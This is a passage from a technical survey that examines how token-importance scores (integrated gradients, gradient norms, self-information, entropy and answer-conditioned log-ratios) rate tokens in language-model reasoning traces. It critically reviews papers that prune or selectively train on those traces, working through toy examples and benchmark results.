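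The baseline determines what the scores add up to. If it replaces the trace's tokens with padding but keeps the question, the total is what the trace adds to the answer's log-likelihood compared with padding. If it replaces the question too, part of the total is assigned to the question's tokens. If the baseline already makes the answer likely, the total is small. In a real model, the points along the path are mixtures of a padding embedding and a word embedding. These mixtures correspond to no word, so the average includes gradients from inputs unlike anything in the model's training.

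In practice, a sum over J evenly spaced points replaces the integral, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. For one copy of "84", a sum that includes the end of the path but not the start gives 1.60 with 5 points and 2.06 with 50, against a true value of 2.11. The method therefore takes much more computation than a single gradient, but the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of tokens if all tokens move together.

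### Pruning with gradient norms

*Accelerating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhuang, Wang and Sun, 2025) uses a gradient norm to shorten reasoning text for training. Its method, Adaptive GoGI-Skip, scores each token by the L1 norm of the gradient of the answer loss (the answer's negative log-likelihood) with respect to the token's hidden state at one layer. This score, called goal-gradient importance, measures local sensitivity, though the paper describes it as measuring a token's functional contribution to the correct answer. As with any gradient norm, a redundant copy of a result can score near zero and a harmful token can score high.

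To choose the layer, they looked for layers where the gradients of the model's next-token predictions were large. This proxy takes little compute, but its gradients concern the next token at each position, not the final answer. For Gemma3-4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, they chose layer 23 of 34. Layer 28 had similarly high maximum scores, but the scores at layer 23 were higher overall. The large gradients appeared at different relative depths in different models, so they could not apply one fixed rule to all of them. They report that, in preliminary experiments, the choice among layers with large gradients made little difference, while layers with gradients near zero did worse.

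Zhuang and colleagues keep a larger share of tokens where the model is less certain. At each position they compute the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the average self-information over all the tokens it could write next. They rescale this to a number between 0 and 1 and use it to set the share of tokens to keep, by default between 20% and 80%. A token must be in the top fifth by gradient score to stay where the model is certain, but only has to be above the bottom fifth where the model is very uncertain. They also limit how many tokens in a row they can delete, and lower that limit where the surrounding entropy is high. The thresholds are percentiles, so multiplying all scores in a text by the same 1 − p would not change which tokens they keep.

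They applied the procedure to 7,472 reference solutions from MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and fine-tuned models on the shortened solutions. The gradients therefore show how a model's prediction of the answer responds to a derivation it didn't write, which may differ from how it responds to its own trace. At test time, the fine-tuned model writes shorter text without computing any gradients.

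The procedure kept 93% of numerals and 91% of operators but only 24% of ordinary language. TokenSkip, a pruning method that uses a general text-compression tool, kept 75% of numerals and 31% of ordinary language at a similar overall length. This pattern is plausible for mathematics, but the procedure also allows hand-set weights for different types of token, and using those weights would directly affect the percentages.

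For Gemma3-4B on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy figures were as follows:

| Training data for Gemma3-4B | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No compression | 6.1 |
| Gradient scores with entropy-controlled thresholds | 5.2 |
| LLMLingua scores with the same thresholds | 4.6 |
| Gradient scores with a fixed share removed | 4.0 |

LLMLingua, the compression tool behind TokenSkip, rates tokens without using the answer. Replacing the gradients with its scores lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Replacing the adaptive thresholds with a fixed share lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, but the resulting model also ran 1.9 times as fast as the uncompressed one, compared with 1.6 times for the full method. The lower accuracy may therefore come from heavier compression rather than from the fixed share itself.

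None of these gaps is good evidence about the scores, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. One problem is worth 3.3 points in a single run and 1.1 points in an average of the three fine-tuning runs that Zhuang and colleagues describe. Gradients and LLMLingua differ by about half of one correct answer out of 90. The evaluation must have differed from their description, because three runs that always take the most probable next token could only average to a multiple of 1.1 points, and none of the four values is one.

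Gradients also did better than LLMLingua on the other three benchmarks, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The largest of these gaps was on GSM8K, with 89.9% against 89.1%. GSM8K has over a thousand test problems, so this result is stronger evidence than the one on AIME, although a gap of that size could still be chance. Together, the four comparisons suggest that gradients are slightly better than LLMLingua for choosing training text, but they don't show that gradients identify the tokens an answer depends on.

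Zhuang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between gradient scores and entropy, with rank correlations mostly below 0.1 in absolute value. They take this as evidence that the two carry different information, and it does make it unlikely that one could simply replace the other. But many of these correlations compare averages and maxima across solutions. Each solution's average gradient includes its own factor of 1 − p, so differences in the model's confidence in the answer add noise to the comparison. The same problem affects their finding that average scores had no clear relation to problem difficulty.

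### Training on segments with large integrated gradients

Researchers used integrated gradients on reasoning text before models wrote traces of thousands of tokens. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter model write short explanations for the answers to commonsense questions, then trained much smaller models on these explanations. The explanations averaged 36 tokens, and keeping only the 15 tokens with the highest integrated gradients worked about as well as keeping them all. On QuaRel, a set of questions about everyday physical relationships, GPT-2 scored 59.1% when trained without explanations, 71.0% with full explanations, 71.3% with the 15 tokens, and 67.1% with the words that human annotators picked as necessary.

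In these training examples the explanation came after the answer, so the small models could not use it when they answered. The result is about which words are useful to learn from, and shuffling the 15 tokens hardly changed it. The choice of tokens may not have mattered much either. Keeping 15 of 36 tokens removes 58% of them, and when Wadhwa and colleagues masked random tokens in explanations placed after the answer, the small models still did better than without explanations until more than 60% of the tokens were masked.

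*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, applies the same score to long traces. The researchers cut each trace into segments at paragraphs that begin with phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which gave about 22 segments per trace in the data that came with their problem set. They then computed integrated gradients for the correct answer at every token, with a padding token as the baseline and 50 points along the path. For a segment S of N tokens, they define two quantities:

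Strength(S) = Σ |IGₙ| / √N

Consistency(S) = |Σ IGₙ| / Σ |IGₙ|

Strength is high if the segment's tokens have large scores of either sign. Consistency is 1 if all the scores have the same sign and close to 0 if positive and negative scores cancel. For example, a segment with token scores of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1 has a strength of 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 and a consistency of 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375.

The researchers take the strongest segments until these make up 70% of the trace's total strength, then drop any with a consistency above 0.8. They reason that scores of only one sign tend to come from shallow text, such as an explanation of a finished answer, while mixed signs reflect a model that weighs possibilities and corrects itself. The mathematics doesn't imply this interpretation. Taking absolute values also gives up completeness. The signed scores of a trace add up to the change in the answer log-likelihood,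 but the absolute values can add up to far more, so a segment's strength is not its share of that change.

The researchers rejected leave-one-out effects because removing a segment that sets up the problem or explores a wrong path usually changes little while the later text remains. They argue that integrated gradients captures this indirect influence. This is partly right, because the later text is also weakened near the baseline, so an early segment can get credit for content that later segments repeat, as each copy of "84" did. But integrated gradients, like leave-one-out, misses any influence an early segment had on what the model wrote later.

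The way integrated gradients divides credit also complicates one of the findings. About 40% of the important segments came after the segment in which the trace first reached the correct answer, and the researchers conclude that later checking and exploration can still be crucial. However, a later segment that merely repeats the answer would also receive part of the credit for it, even if the model didn't need the repetition.

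As a more direct check, they fed the model one segment at a time, made it answer after each, and estimated the probability of the correct answer from 32 sampled responses. Segments they had labelled important raised this probability more than the others did. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the 70% threshold partly to make it large. They had also argued that the same measurement undervalues early segments.

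The training experiments used 817 problems from LIMO, a small set of difficult mathematics problems. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* keeps the whole trace in the model's input during fine-tuning but counts only the tokens in important segments towards the loss, so the model learns to generate those segments and not the rest. The main results are averages over six benchmarks, five in mathematics and quantitative science and one of graduate-level science questions. "Greedy" accuracy is measured with the most probable token chosen at every step, and "sampled" accuracy averages 6 or 32 random responses per problem.

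| Model | Greedy, whole trace | Greedy, important segments | Sampled, whole trace | Sampled, important segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.8 | 46.9 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.1 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2 | 45.6 | 43.4 | 45.0 |

The researchers report an improvement of up to 4.7%, which is the relative gain from 44.8 to 46.9, or 2.1 percentage points. With greedy decoding, the smallest model's responses also became 18% shorter. With sampling, it gained 0.8 points and its responses became 6.5% shorter.

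The sampled results are more reliable because the greedy ones depend heavily on a few problems. In the smallest model's greedy results, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 40.0%, which is four more problems out of 30. On AMC 2023, another competition set, it fell from 70% to 60%. The average weights all six benchmarks equally, so those four AIME problems added 2.2 points, more than the whole net gain. The greedy baseline also varies more. Fine-tuning on whole traces gives a greedy accuracy of 44.8 in most of the comparisons but 43.5 in the one on pruning, while the sampled values are 50.9 and 50.7. When the researchers changed the phrases at which they cut the traces, greedy accuracy rose from 46.9 to 51.5, while sampled accuracy fell only from 51.7 to 51.5.

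A comparison of several ways to choose the training text, all with the smallest model, comes closer to testing the score itself:

| Text that counts towards the loss | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Random segments | 45.1 | 50.8 |
| Tokens with the largest absolute integrated gradients | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| Segments that directly raise confidence in the correct answer | 44.7 | 50.3 |
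| Segments whose removal makes the trace less predictable | 44.7 | 50.2 |
| Segments with high entropy | 44.5 | 51.2 |
| Everything up to the first correct answer | 46.2 | 51.0 |
| Segments with high strength | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| Segments with high strength, without the most consistent | 46.9 | 51.7 |

In the sampled results, segments chosen by strength and consistency beat random segments by 0.9 points, but individual tokens chosen by integrated gradients did no better than random segments. The score therefore seems somewhat useful for ranking whole passages, where errors on single tokens may average out, but there is little reason here to trust it for individual tokens. The consistency filter added 0.3 points to sampled accuracy and nothing to greedy accuracy, though it shortened the greedy responses further.

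Deleting the unimportant segments instead of masking their loss gave an accuracy of 43.9 with greedy decoding and 49.2 with sampling. Sampled accuracy was at least 1.5 points below both baselines, while greedy accuracy was below only one of them. So the low-scoring segments still contained something useful for training, even if only the connections between the other segments.

Computing the scores took about 7 GPU-hours for each set of traces, nearly as much as the 8 GPU-hours for fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model. That is acceptable for preparing training data, but it makes gradient scores somewhat less appealing as a lower-compute alternative to ablation.

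### Other quantities that go by the name of gradient

Some papers report token-level gradients that don't measure how the answer depends on a token. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) inserts a few adjustable vectors between the hidden states of the prompt and those of the response at one of the model's layers. It tunes these vectors separately for each problem and keeps the model's weights fixed. It defines the "gradient strength" of a written token as the L2 norm of the token's gradient with respect to the inserted vectors, which measures how strongly the vectors affect the probability of that token. A score for answer dependence would instead use the gradient of the answer's log-likelihood with respect to the token.

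In Yu and colleagues' tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, connecting words such as "because" and "therefore" had the highest gradient strength on three benchmarks. They conclude that the inserted vectors mainly influence how the model moves from one step to the next. This does not show that the final answer depends most on the word "therefore". Predictability may also explain part of the pattern. If the derivative is that of the token's log-probability, as in the objective they optimise, it contains a factor of one minus the token's probability. In the egg trace this factor is 0.95 for "So" and 0.02 for "84", which strongly favours "So" regardless of the vectors' effect.

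*GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses the size of a gradient to decide which tokens to train on in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several responses to each problem, then is updated to make the tokens in the better responses more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. The gradient is that of each token's term in the training objective with respect to the model's weights, and its size describes how much the token would change the model in the next update.

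Computing this gradient for every token would take too long, so the method approximates its size by

δ = |E · ω|

where E is the entropy at the token's position and ω is a coefficient that training computes anyway. The coefficient depends mainly on how much better or worse the response did than the others for the same problem. It also includes a clipping rule that cancels updates when a token's probability has already moved too far and, in some versions, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Entropy can stand in for the rest of the gradient because, as Lv and colleagues prove, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores shrinks roughly in step with the entropy as the token approaches certainty. Training on the top 20% of tokens by this score gave about 1 to 3 percentage points more on mathematics benchmarks than choosing them by entropy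 alone.

A high δ means that a token is useful for updating the model, but the answer may well not depend on that token. If every sampled response to the egg problem ends in 84, they all get the same reward. Without the penalty term, ω is then zero, so every token in every trace scores zero. Even when the rewards differ, the "84" in the trace scores low because the model was almost certain to write it, although removing it lowers the answer's likelihood more than any other single deletion in the toy model.

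## Scores from the model's own token probabilities

A gradient requires a backward pass, but the probabilities of the written tokens take almost no extra compute, because the model already calculates them as it writes the trace. The simplest score built from them, self-information, doesn't involve the answer. Researchers can include the answer by running one more forward pass, but a result the model could easily predict, such as the "84" in the egg trace, still scores close to zero.

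### Self-information and entropy

With c<ᵢ for the trace before token i, the self-information of the written token is

sᵢ = −log p(cᵢ | x, c<ᵢ)

and the entropy at its position, which averages self-information over every possible token v, is

Hᵢ = −Σᵥ p(v | x, c<ᵢ) · log p(v | x, c<ᵢ)

Suppose the model could open the egg trace with "7" (probability 0.50), "We" (0.30), "To" (0.15) or "So" (0.05). The entropy is 1.14 nats whichever token the software draws. The self-information is 0.69 nats if it draws "7" and 3.00 nats if it draws "So".

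Entropy and self-information can also differ sharply where the model is confident. If the model gives "84" a probability of 0.98 and "74" the remaining 0.02, the entropy is only 0.10 nats. The self-information is 0.02 nats if "84" is drawn and 3.91 nats if "74" is drawn. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, while self-information measures how unlikely the drawn token was. A score based on entropy alone therefore rates the correct "84" and the mistaken "74" identically.

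### The argument from text compression

Self-information became popular as an importance score through work on shortening prompts. *Unlocking Context Constraints of LLMs* (2023) introduced Selective Context, which removes the parts of a prompt with the lowest self-information. Removing single tokens can leave disjointed text, so the method can also score whole phrases or sentences by summing the self-information of their tokens (*Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, 2023). LLMLingua followed that year and combined coarse and fine compression.

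These tools assume that a reader can fill in a missing word if the earlier text makes it nearly certain. This works well for the "of" in "the United States of America". It works less well for a reasoning trace because sᵢ is computed only from the question and the earlier trace, so a token can score high without affecting the answer. The score also doesn't account for the computation needed to fill in a missing token, which is trivial for "of" but may be considerable for the product of two four-digit numbers.

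This is why self-information ranks "So" above "84" in the egg trace, although "84" has the larger leave-one-out effect. Entropy has the same weakness. *CAST* (2026), a method for training one model on another's predictions, gives more credit to high-entropy positions. In a recorded six-token stretch that included 2⁶, three high-entropy tokens received all the credit, and the nearly certain digits and operator received effectively none. Over the whole response, digits and operators received 0.30 times the credit they would have received under an equal division.

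### Adding the answer

One repair is to ask how much more predictable a token becomes when the model also knows the answer:

rᵢ = log p(cᵢ | x, a, c<ᵢ) − log p(cᵢ | x, c<ᵢ)

The **answer-conditioned score** is how much a token's self-information falls when the prompt includes the answer. To compute it, a researcher runs the model over the finished trace twice, with and without the answer in the prompt, and takes the log of the token's probability with the answer divided by its probability without it. Several training methods use the same log-ratio, sometimes with a worked solution instead of the bare answer. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) calls it "privileged information gain".

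Bayes' rule connects this score to the answer log-likelihood. Suppose that all the probabilities come from one joint distribution over traces and answers. We can then write the probability that the next token is cᵢ and the eventual answer is a in two ways:

p(cᵢ | x, c<ᵢ) · p(a | x, c≤ᵢ) = p(a | x, c<ᵢ) · p(cᵢ | x, a, c<ᵢ)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

rᵢ = log p(a | x, c≤ᵢ) − log p(a | x, c<ᵢ)

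The score equals the gain in the answer's log-likelihood from appending the token. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (Li, Hong and Lan, 2026) proves the same identity for the event that the final answer is correct, instead of for a particular answer.

Suppose that after "So we" the model writes "multiply" with probability 0.70 and "add" with probability 0.30. It ends at 84 in 95% of continuations after "multiply" and in 10% after "add". Before it chooses, the probability of ending at 84 is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.695. Writing "multiply" therefore raises the log-probability of ending at 84 by log(0.95 / 0.695) = 0.31 nats. Conversely, knowing that the answer is 84 raises the probability of "multiply" from 0.70 to 0.665 / 0.695 = 0.957, which is also a gain of log(0.957 / 0.70) = 0.31 nats.

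The probability p(a | x, c≤ᵢ) averages over all possible continuations of the trace, so the ideal score compares the written token with the model's typical choice at that point and lets the later text vary. The score is therefore related to the resampling effect, and "multiply" can score 0.31 nats even though its fixed-trace effect is close to zero.

When we add up the gains over the trace, each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the ends survive:

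Σᵢ rᵢ = log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x)

The scores thus sum to what the whole trace adds to the answer's log-likelihood. Each token's score depends on the order of the tokens, since it measures the gain given the earlier ones, and this limits the scores' use for pruning. *IAPO* (2026) uses the average of this gain over possible tokens and answers, known as conditional mutual information, and claims that keeping the k tokens with the highest values best preserves the information in the trace, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a trace contains two random digits and the answer is the last digit of their sum. The first digit alone reveals nothing about the answer, so it scores zero and the second gets the whole gain. Keeping only the second digit would also reveal nothing about the answer.

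### Why a predictable result scores low

A probability is at most 1, so log p(cᵢ | x, a, c<ᵢ) is at most zero. Hence

rᵢ ≤ −log p(cᵢ | x, c<ᵢ) = sᵢ

The answer-conditioned score cannot exceed the token's self-information. This limit doesn't depend on Bayes' rule, so it holds for any pair of probabilities from a real model. The score has no corresponding lower limit, and writing "add" in the example scores −1.94 nats.

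For "84" the limit is 0.02 nats, however much the answer depends on that number. We can also calculate the ideal score directly from the toy model's answer probabilities, which are 0.98 with "84" in the trace and 0.12 without it. If we treat a wrong product like a missing one, the probability that the model's final answer is 84 is already about 0.965 just before it writes the product. Writing "84" raises that probability to 0.982, a gain of 0.02 nats.

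| Token | Self-information | Answer-conditioned score (ideal) | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "multiply" | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0 |
| "84" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.11 |

Conditioning on the answer corrects the score of "So" but not the score of "84". The correction for "So" relies on the assumption that every opening leads to 84 equally often.

The same limit applies, on average, to whole steps. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) proves that the information a step adds about the answer, given all the other steps, is at most the step's entropy given the earlier steps. The paper uses this to argue that low-entropy steps contribute little. The inequality is correct, but it limits only information, and the harm from deleting a step can be much larger than the information the step carries. The inequality also gives only an upper bound, so a high-entropy step may still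 add nothing.

The total is also limited by how much information the answer contains. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so learning one provides at most log 1000 = 6.9 nats on average. Li and colleagues point out that an answer-conditioned model has to spread this over about 500 positions, which leaves 0.014 nats per token. For a trace of 4,208 tokens, it would be 0.0016 nats per token.

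They also measured the scores on 1,024 responses per benchmark from Qwen3-8B. With only the bare answer in the prompt, the average size of the shift was 0.039 nats per token on AIME and 0.089 on a set of MATH problems with numerical answers. (The AIME figure can exceed 0.014 because it ignores signs, while positive and negative shifts partly cancel in the total.) On two benchmarks where the prompt contained a full worked solution, the averages were 0.90 and 0.53. With bare answers, the shift rose mainly near the end of the response, where the answer directly determines the next token. Most of a long trace therefore gets scores near zero, and small errors in the probabilities could easily change the ranking.

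### Information that a model can use

Writing "84" after "7 × 12 =" adds no information for an ideal reader, who already knows the product. But a real model has limited computation per token. If it has to produce the answer immediately, it does not have to do the multiplication when the product is already in the text.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure that takes this into account. They start from a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. The uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve:

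H_V(Y | X) = infimum over f in V of the average of −log f(y | x)

The usable information that X carries about Y is the reduction from the uncertainty without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Processing X can increase this quantity when V is restricted, but not when V contains every possible function, because it is then ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries the same mutual information about the sender's plans as its plain text, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it. Decrypting the message creates usable information for a reader who couldn't decrypt it themselves. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect as making existing information more usable without creating new information in the ordinary sense.

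A written product helps a language model roughly as decryption helps that reader. If the toy model must answer the egg question at once, "84" is worth 2.11 nats, its full leave-one-out effect. That value is for one case and one fixed model, whereas usable information averages over cases and takes the best predictor in V. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that pointwise usable information, the version for a single case, can be negative when a predictor does better without the input.

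Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, measure the information gain of each reasoning step. They fine-tune a separate supervisor model to predict the correct answer directly from the trace up to a given step. A step's gain is the fall in the supervisor's average loss from adding that step. They assume that once a model reaches a kind of sub-task it never learned, no later step adds information about the correct answer. Under this assumption, a gain that drops to zero and stays there marks the point of failure. On toy arithmetic and two sets of mathematics problems, they report that this method found faulty steps better than methods that judge each step by the final result.

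Ton and colleagues define the gain as conditional mutual information, which, taken literally, is zero for correct arithmetic. In their example, a model must find z = 2(u + v) for u = 12 and v = 13. The problem already determines z, so writing the sum 25 adds no information about it. Positive gains on such steps have to come from the limits of the supervisor, which can predict z more easily from 2 × 25 than from the original problem. The method therefore makes more sense as an estimate of usable information, meaning information the supervisor can use to predict the correct answer. The original model may have used different information to reach its own answer.

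### Where real models depart from the identity

Instead of using the supervisor, we can get an answer from an unfinished trace by making the original model answer early. *Think or Not?* (2025) appends a prompt for the final answer after each step and records the fall in entropy over a list of candidate answers, along with the change in the correct answer's probability. An early answer gives the probability that the model says a now, whereas the p(a | x, c≤ᵢ) in the identity is the probability that it would eventually reach a if it kept writing.

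Just before the product "84", the toy model has a 96.5% chance of ending at 84 if it continues and a 12% chance of saying 84 if it has to answer at once. Appending the product raises the log-probability of 84 by 0.02 nats by the first measure and 2.11 by the second, a difference of about a factor of 100. Scoring by the early answer therefore counts the computation that the token saves, which the answer-conditioned score leaves out.

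*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a model's forecasts with and without reasoning. When forced to skip the reasoning, the model gave the answer it gave most often when allowed to reason on 67% of test questions, and on 56% of those from the first quarter of 2026.

The other side of the identity is also hard to get from a real model. Placing "the answer is 84" in the prompt changes the text the model continues. The model might skip the calculation or refer to the given answer, and its probabilities would then differ from those of its ordinary traces that end at 84. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, make this objection to a related score, the difference between a token's log-probability after a helpful explanation and after a misleading one. Bayes' rule would justify the score if the two prompts reproduced the model's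 successful and failed traces, but free-form explanations are not guaranteed to do so.

They tested the score by averaging it over each response and checking whether correct responses scored higher than incorrect ones. With gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, a randomly chosen correct response scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. Another model, given the same inputs and asked to judge, picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs contained information about correctness that the token probabilities did not reflect.

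In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues put only the correct answer in the prompt, which is closer to the score defined here. On biology questions with Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 81% when the model wrote a reasoning trace first and 92% when it didn't. Both are much better than chance, but the average covers the whole response, including any words that state the answer. Those words alone could separate correct responses from incorrect ones, so the result is weak evidence about the reasoning tokens.

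*OPPO* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) comes closer to testing the sum. It adds up answer-conditioned scores along a trace to keep a running estimate of the probability of success. On 200 traces for MATH-500 problems, the gap between the total credit and the actual outcome grew with trace length. Incoherent probabilities may contribute to this error, but so do two features of the method. It caps extreme scores, and it updates the log-odds of success using rᵢ, whereas Bayes' rule requires a comparison with the token's probability in failed traces. For "multiply" in the example above, the correct update is 2.12, but the method would use 0.31.

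Some models also fail more general tests of coherence, which is a reason for caution about the answer-conditioned score. If a model's beliefs are coherent, its current belief doesn't predict which way that belief will move next. For example, the weighted average after "multiply" and "add" had to equal the earlier 0.695. *Martingale Score* (2025) tested this property in models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 and found that their beliefs tended to move further towards whatever they had favoured at the start. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the probabilities that models gave within a single dialogue mostly obeyed the basic axioms, but after a few experiments they were far from what Bayes' rule prescribed. Neither paper tested the answer-conditioned score, so the size of its error for reasoning tokens is uncertain.

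### Conditional token selection

In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) shorten traces for training using a score related to the answer-conditioned score. They found that an ordinary model used as the scorer tended to remove common numbers and symbols. In one trace it dropped the 3 from "1/3", and in another it dropped v, the variable for a speed that later equations needed. The upper limit would produce this kind of error, because such symbols are often easy to predict.

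Their method, conditional token selection, therefore uses a specially trained scorer. They took 9,300 mathematics problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and had DeepSeek-R1 select the most important tokens, which cut the traces from 54 million tokens to 8 million. They then fine-tuned a smaller model to predict the condensed traces from the question and the answer. This probably helps the scorer assign high probability to symbols and low probability to filler words. But the score also partly reproduces DeepSeek-R1's selection of which words matter, and nobody tested that selection by deleting those words and measuring the effect on the answer.

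The score is a difference of perplexities. For a single token, perplexity is just one divided by its probability, so the printed formula amounts to

rᵢ = 1 / p(cᵢ | c<ᵢ) − 1 / p(cᵢ | x, a, c<ᵢ)

This score differs from the log-ratio in two ways. First, it gives far more weight to rare tokens. If the question and answer double a token's probability, the score is 50 when the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 but only 1 when it rises from 0.50 to 1.00. The log-ratio is 0.69 in both cases. Second, the first term omits the question as well as the answer, so a token can score high because it repeats the question. For example, the "12" in the egg trace has a low probability without the question, which gives the number of eggs in a crate, so it would score high whatever the answer was.

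The score still has an upper limit, which is now 1 / p(cᵢ | c<ᵢ) − 1. If omitting the question leaves the probabilities of "So" and "84" unchanged, the limit is 19 for "So" and 0.02 for "84".

Yuan and colleagues cut each trace into equal segments, kept the highest-scoring share of tokens in each, and fine-tuned three models on the shortened traces. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on MATH-500. The same model reached 90.2% when trained on the full traces.

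| Intended share of tokens kept | LLMLingua | TokenSkip | Conditional token selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.4 | 86.6 | 91.6 |
| 80% | 65.6 | 83.4 | 90.8 |
| 70% | 60.4 | 78.2 | 86.4 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 62.8 | 81.0 |
| 50% | 53.6 | 47.8 | 75.6 |

The actual shares of tokens kept were not quite equal. In the last row, conditional token selection kept 58%, LLMLingua 55% and TokenSkip 50%. Conditional token selection still did clearly better with 58% than either other method did with 62%, so the extra tokens don't explain its lead.

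Some of TokenSkip's losses come instead from models that don't stop generating. As the training traces got shorter, the average response on MATH-500 grew from 4,941 to 9,824 tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that the models often repeated phrases until they reached the length limit, and suspect that TokenSkip had removed the tokens that bring reasoning to a close. A model trained on shortened traces needs to learn when to stop, but that is a separate issue from which tokens the original answer depended on.

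The most striking reported gain is on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 60.6% when the method removed 13% of the training tokens, and responses became 13% shorter. Accuracy then fell to 53.5% with 19% removed and rose to 57.1% with 26% removed. This uneven pattern suggests that much of the gain is due to chance.

In an ablation on MATH-500, conditioning on both the question and the answer raised accuracy considerably with either scorer, and the special training added a smaller amount. This is decent evidence that context improves the selection of tokens for training. But because the question and answer were given together, we can't tell from this ablation how much of the improvement came from the answer.

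### Counting predictable tokens as important

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, turn the argument from compression around. They treat confidently written tokens as the core of a trace and unlikely ones as hesitant filler. Their score takes each token's log-probability, subtracts the average for the response and divides by the standard deviation:

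NormLPᵢ = (log p(cᵢ | x, c<ᵢ) − mean) / standard deviation

A positive value means the token was more predictable than average. In the egg trace, "84" would score high and "So" low. This matches their leave-one-out effects only by coincidence, because the score, like self-information, doesn't use the answer. A closing bracket or the second half of a long word would also count as core.

Zeng and colleagues discuss four uses of "Wait" in one trace as evidence about single tokens. The first two, with scores of +0.47 and +0.22, introduced useful corrections. The later two, with scores of −3.87 and −4.13, began confused or repetitive passages, one of which was 700 tokens long. They judged usefulness by reading the trace. They don't report removing any of the four or letting the model continue differently, so it's unknown whether the answer depended on them.

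They also compute the share of a response's tokens that have a positive score, which they call TokenProbe. Responses with a higher share were more often correct and used fewer tokens. Problem difficulty could explain much of this, since easy problems tend to produce short, confident and correct responses. The share also doesn't measure overall confidence, although they suggest it does. Doubling every log-probability in a response would make the model much less confident but leave every normalised score, and therefore the share, unchanged.

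For training, they mark the stretches with the highest total scores as core. The first version of their method penalises the remaining tokens once a response exceeds a length budget, and the second also rewards core tokens in correct responses. With the first version, Qwen-8B's average response length on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. With the second, accuracy was 68.3% and responses averaged 2,313 tokens. Smaller models did less well, with DeepScaleR-1.5B losing more than three percentage points of accuracy under either version.

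The evaluation stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, and the original Qwen-8B averaged 7,737 on AIME, so the limit probably cut off many of its responses before they reached an answer. Shorter responses would have scored better for that reason alone. Both versions also directly push responses to be shorter, so testing whether the normalised probabilities identified the right tokens would require a comparison that applied the same pressure to randomly chosen tokens.

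## Whether predictable or surprising text can be pruned

Zeng, Hua and colleagues treat predictable tokens as the core of a trace, but they are filler according to the argument from text compression. Researchers who prune traces disagree in the same way. Some remove text that the model found predictable because they expect it to add little, while others remove text where the model was uncertain because they regard it as noise. Both groups report that accuracy hardly falls. Both results could hold if traces are so repetitive that almost any moderate pruning is harmless, so they mean little without a comparison with text removed at random.

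### Removing low-entropy steps

*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (ICLR 2026) argues for removing predictable text. The researchers split a trace into steps at blank lines, compute each step's entropy and replace the lowest-entropy steps with a SKIP placeholder. They then measure a fixed-trace effect by giving the model the question and the shortened trace and having it write only the final answer.

The pilot used 50 mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model scored 74% with its full traces, and accuracy held until the researchers had removed more than 80% of the steps, starting with the lowest-entropy ones. When they removed steps at random, accuracy began to fall at 40%. When they removed the highest-entropy steps first, it fell immediately, and beyond 40% the model did worse than with no trace.

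Entropy's apparently large advantage in the pilot may mainly show that removing short steps does less harm than removing long ones. The 80% of steps that the researchers could remove, those with the lowest entropy, held only about 40% of the tokens, so the average removed step was about a sixth as long as the average step they kept. On GSM8K, replacing 80% of the same model's steps shortened the traces by only 1.3%. Random removal takes long and short steps alike, so removing 40% of the steps also removes about 40% of the tokens. Measured in tokens, the two methods therefore started to lose accuracy at about the same point.

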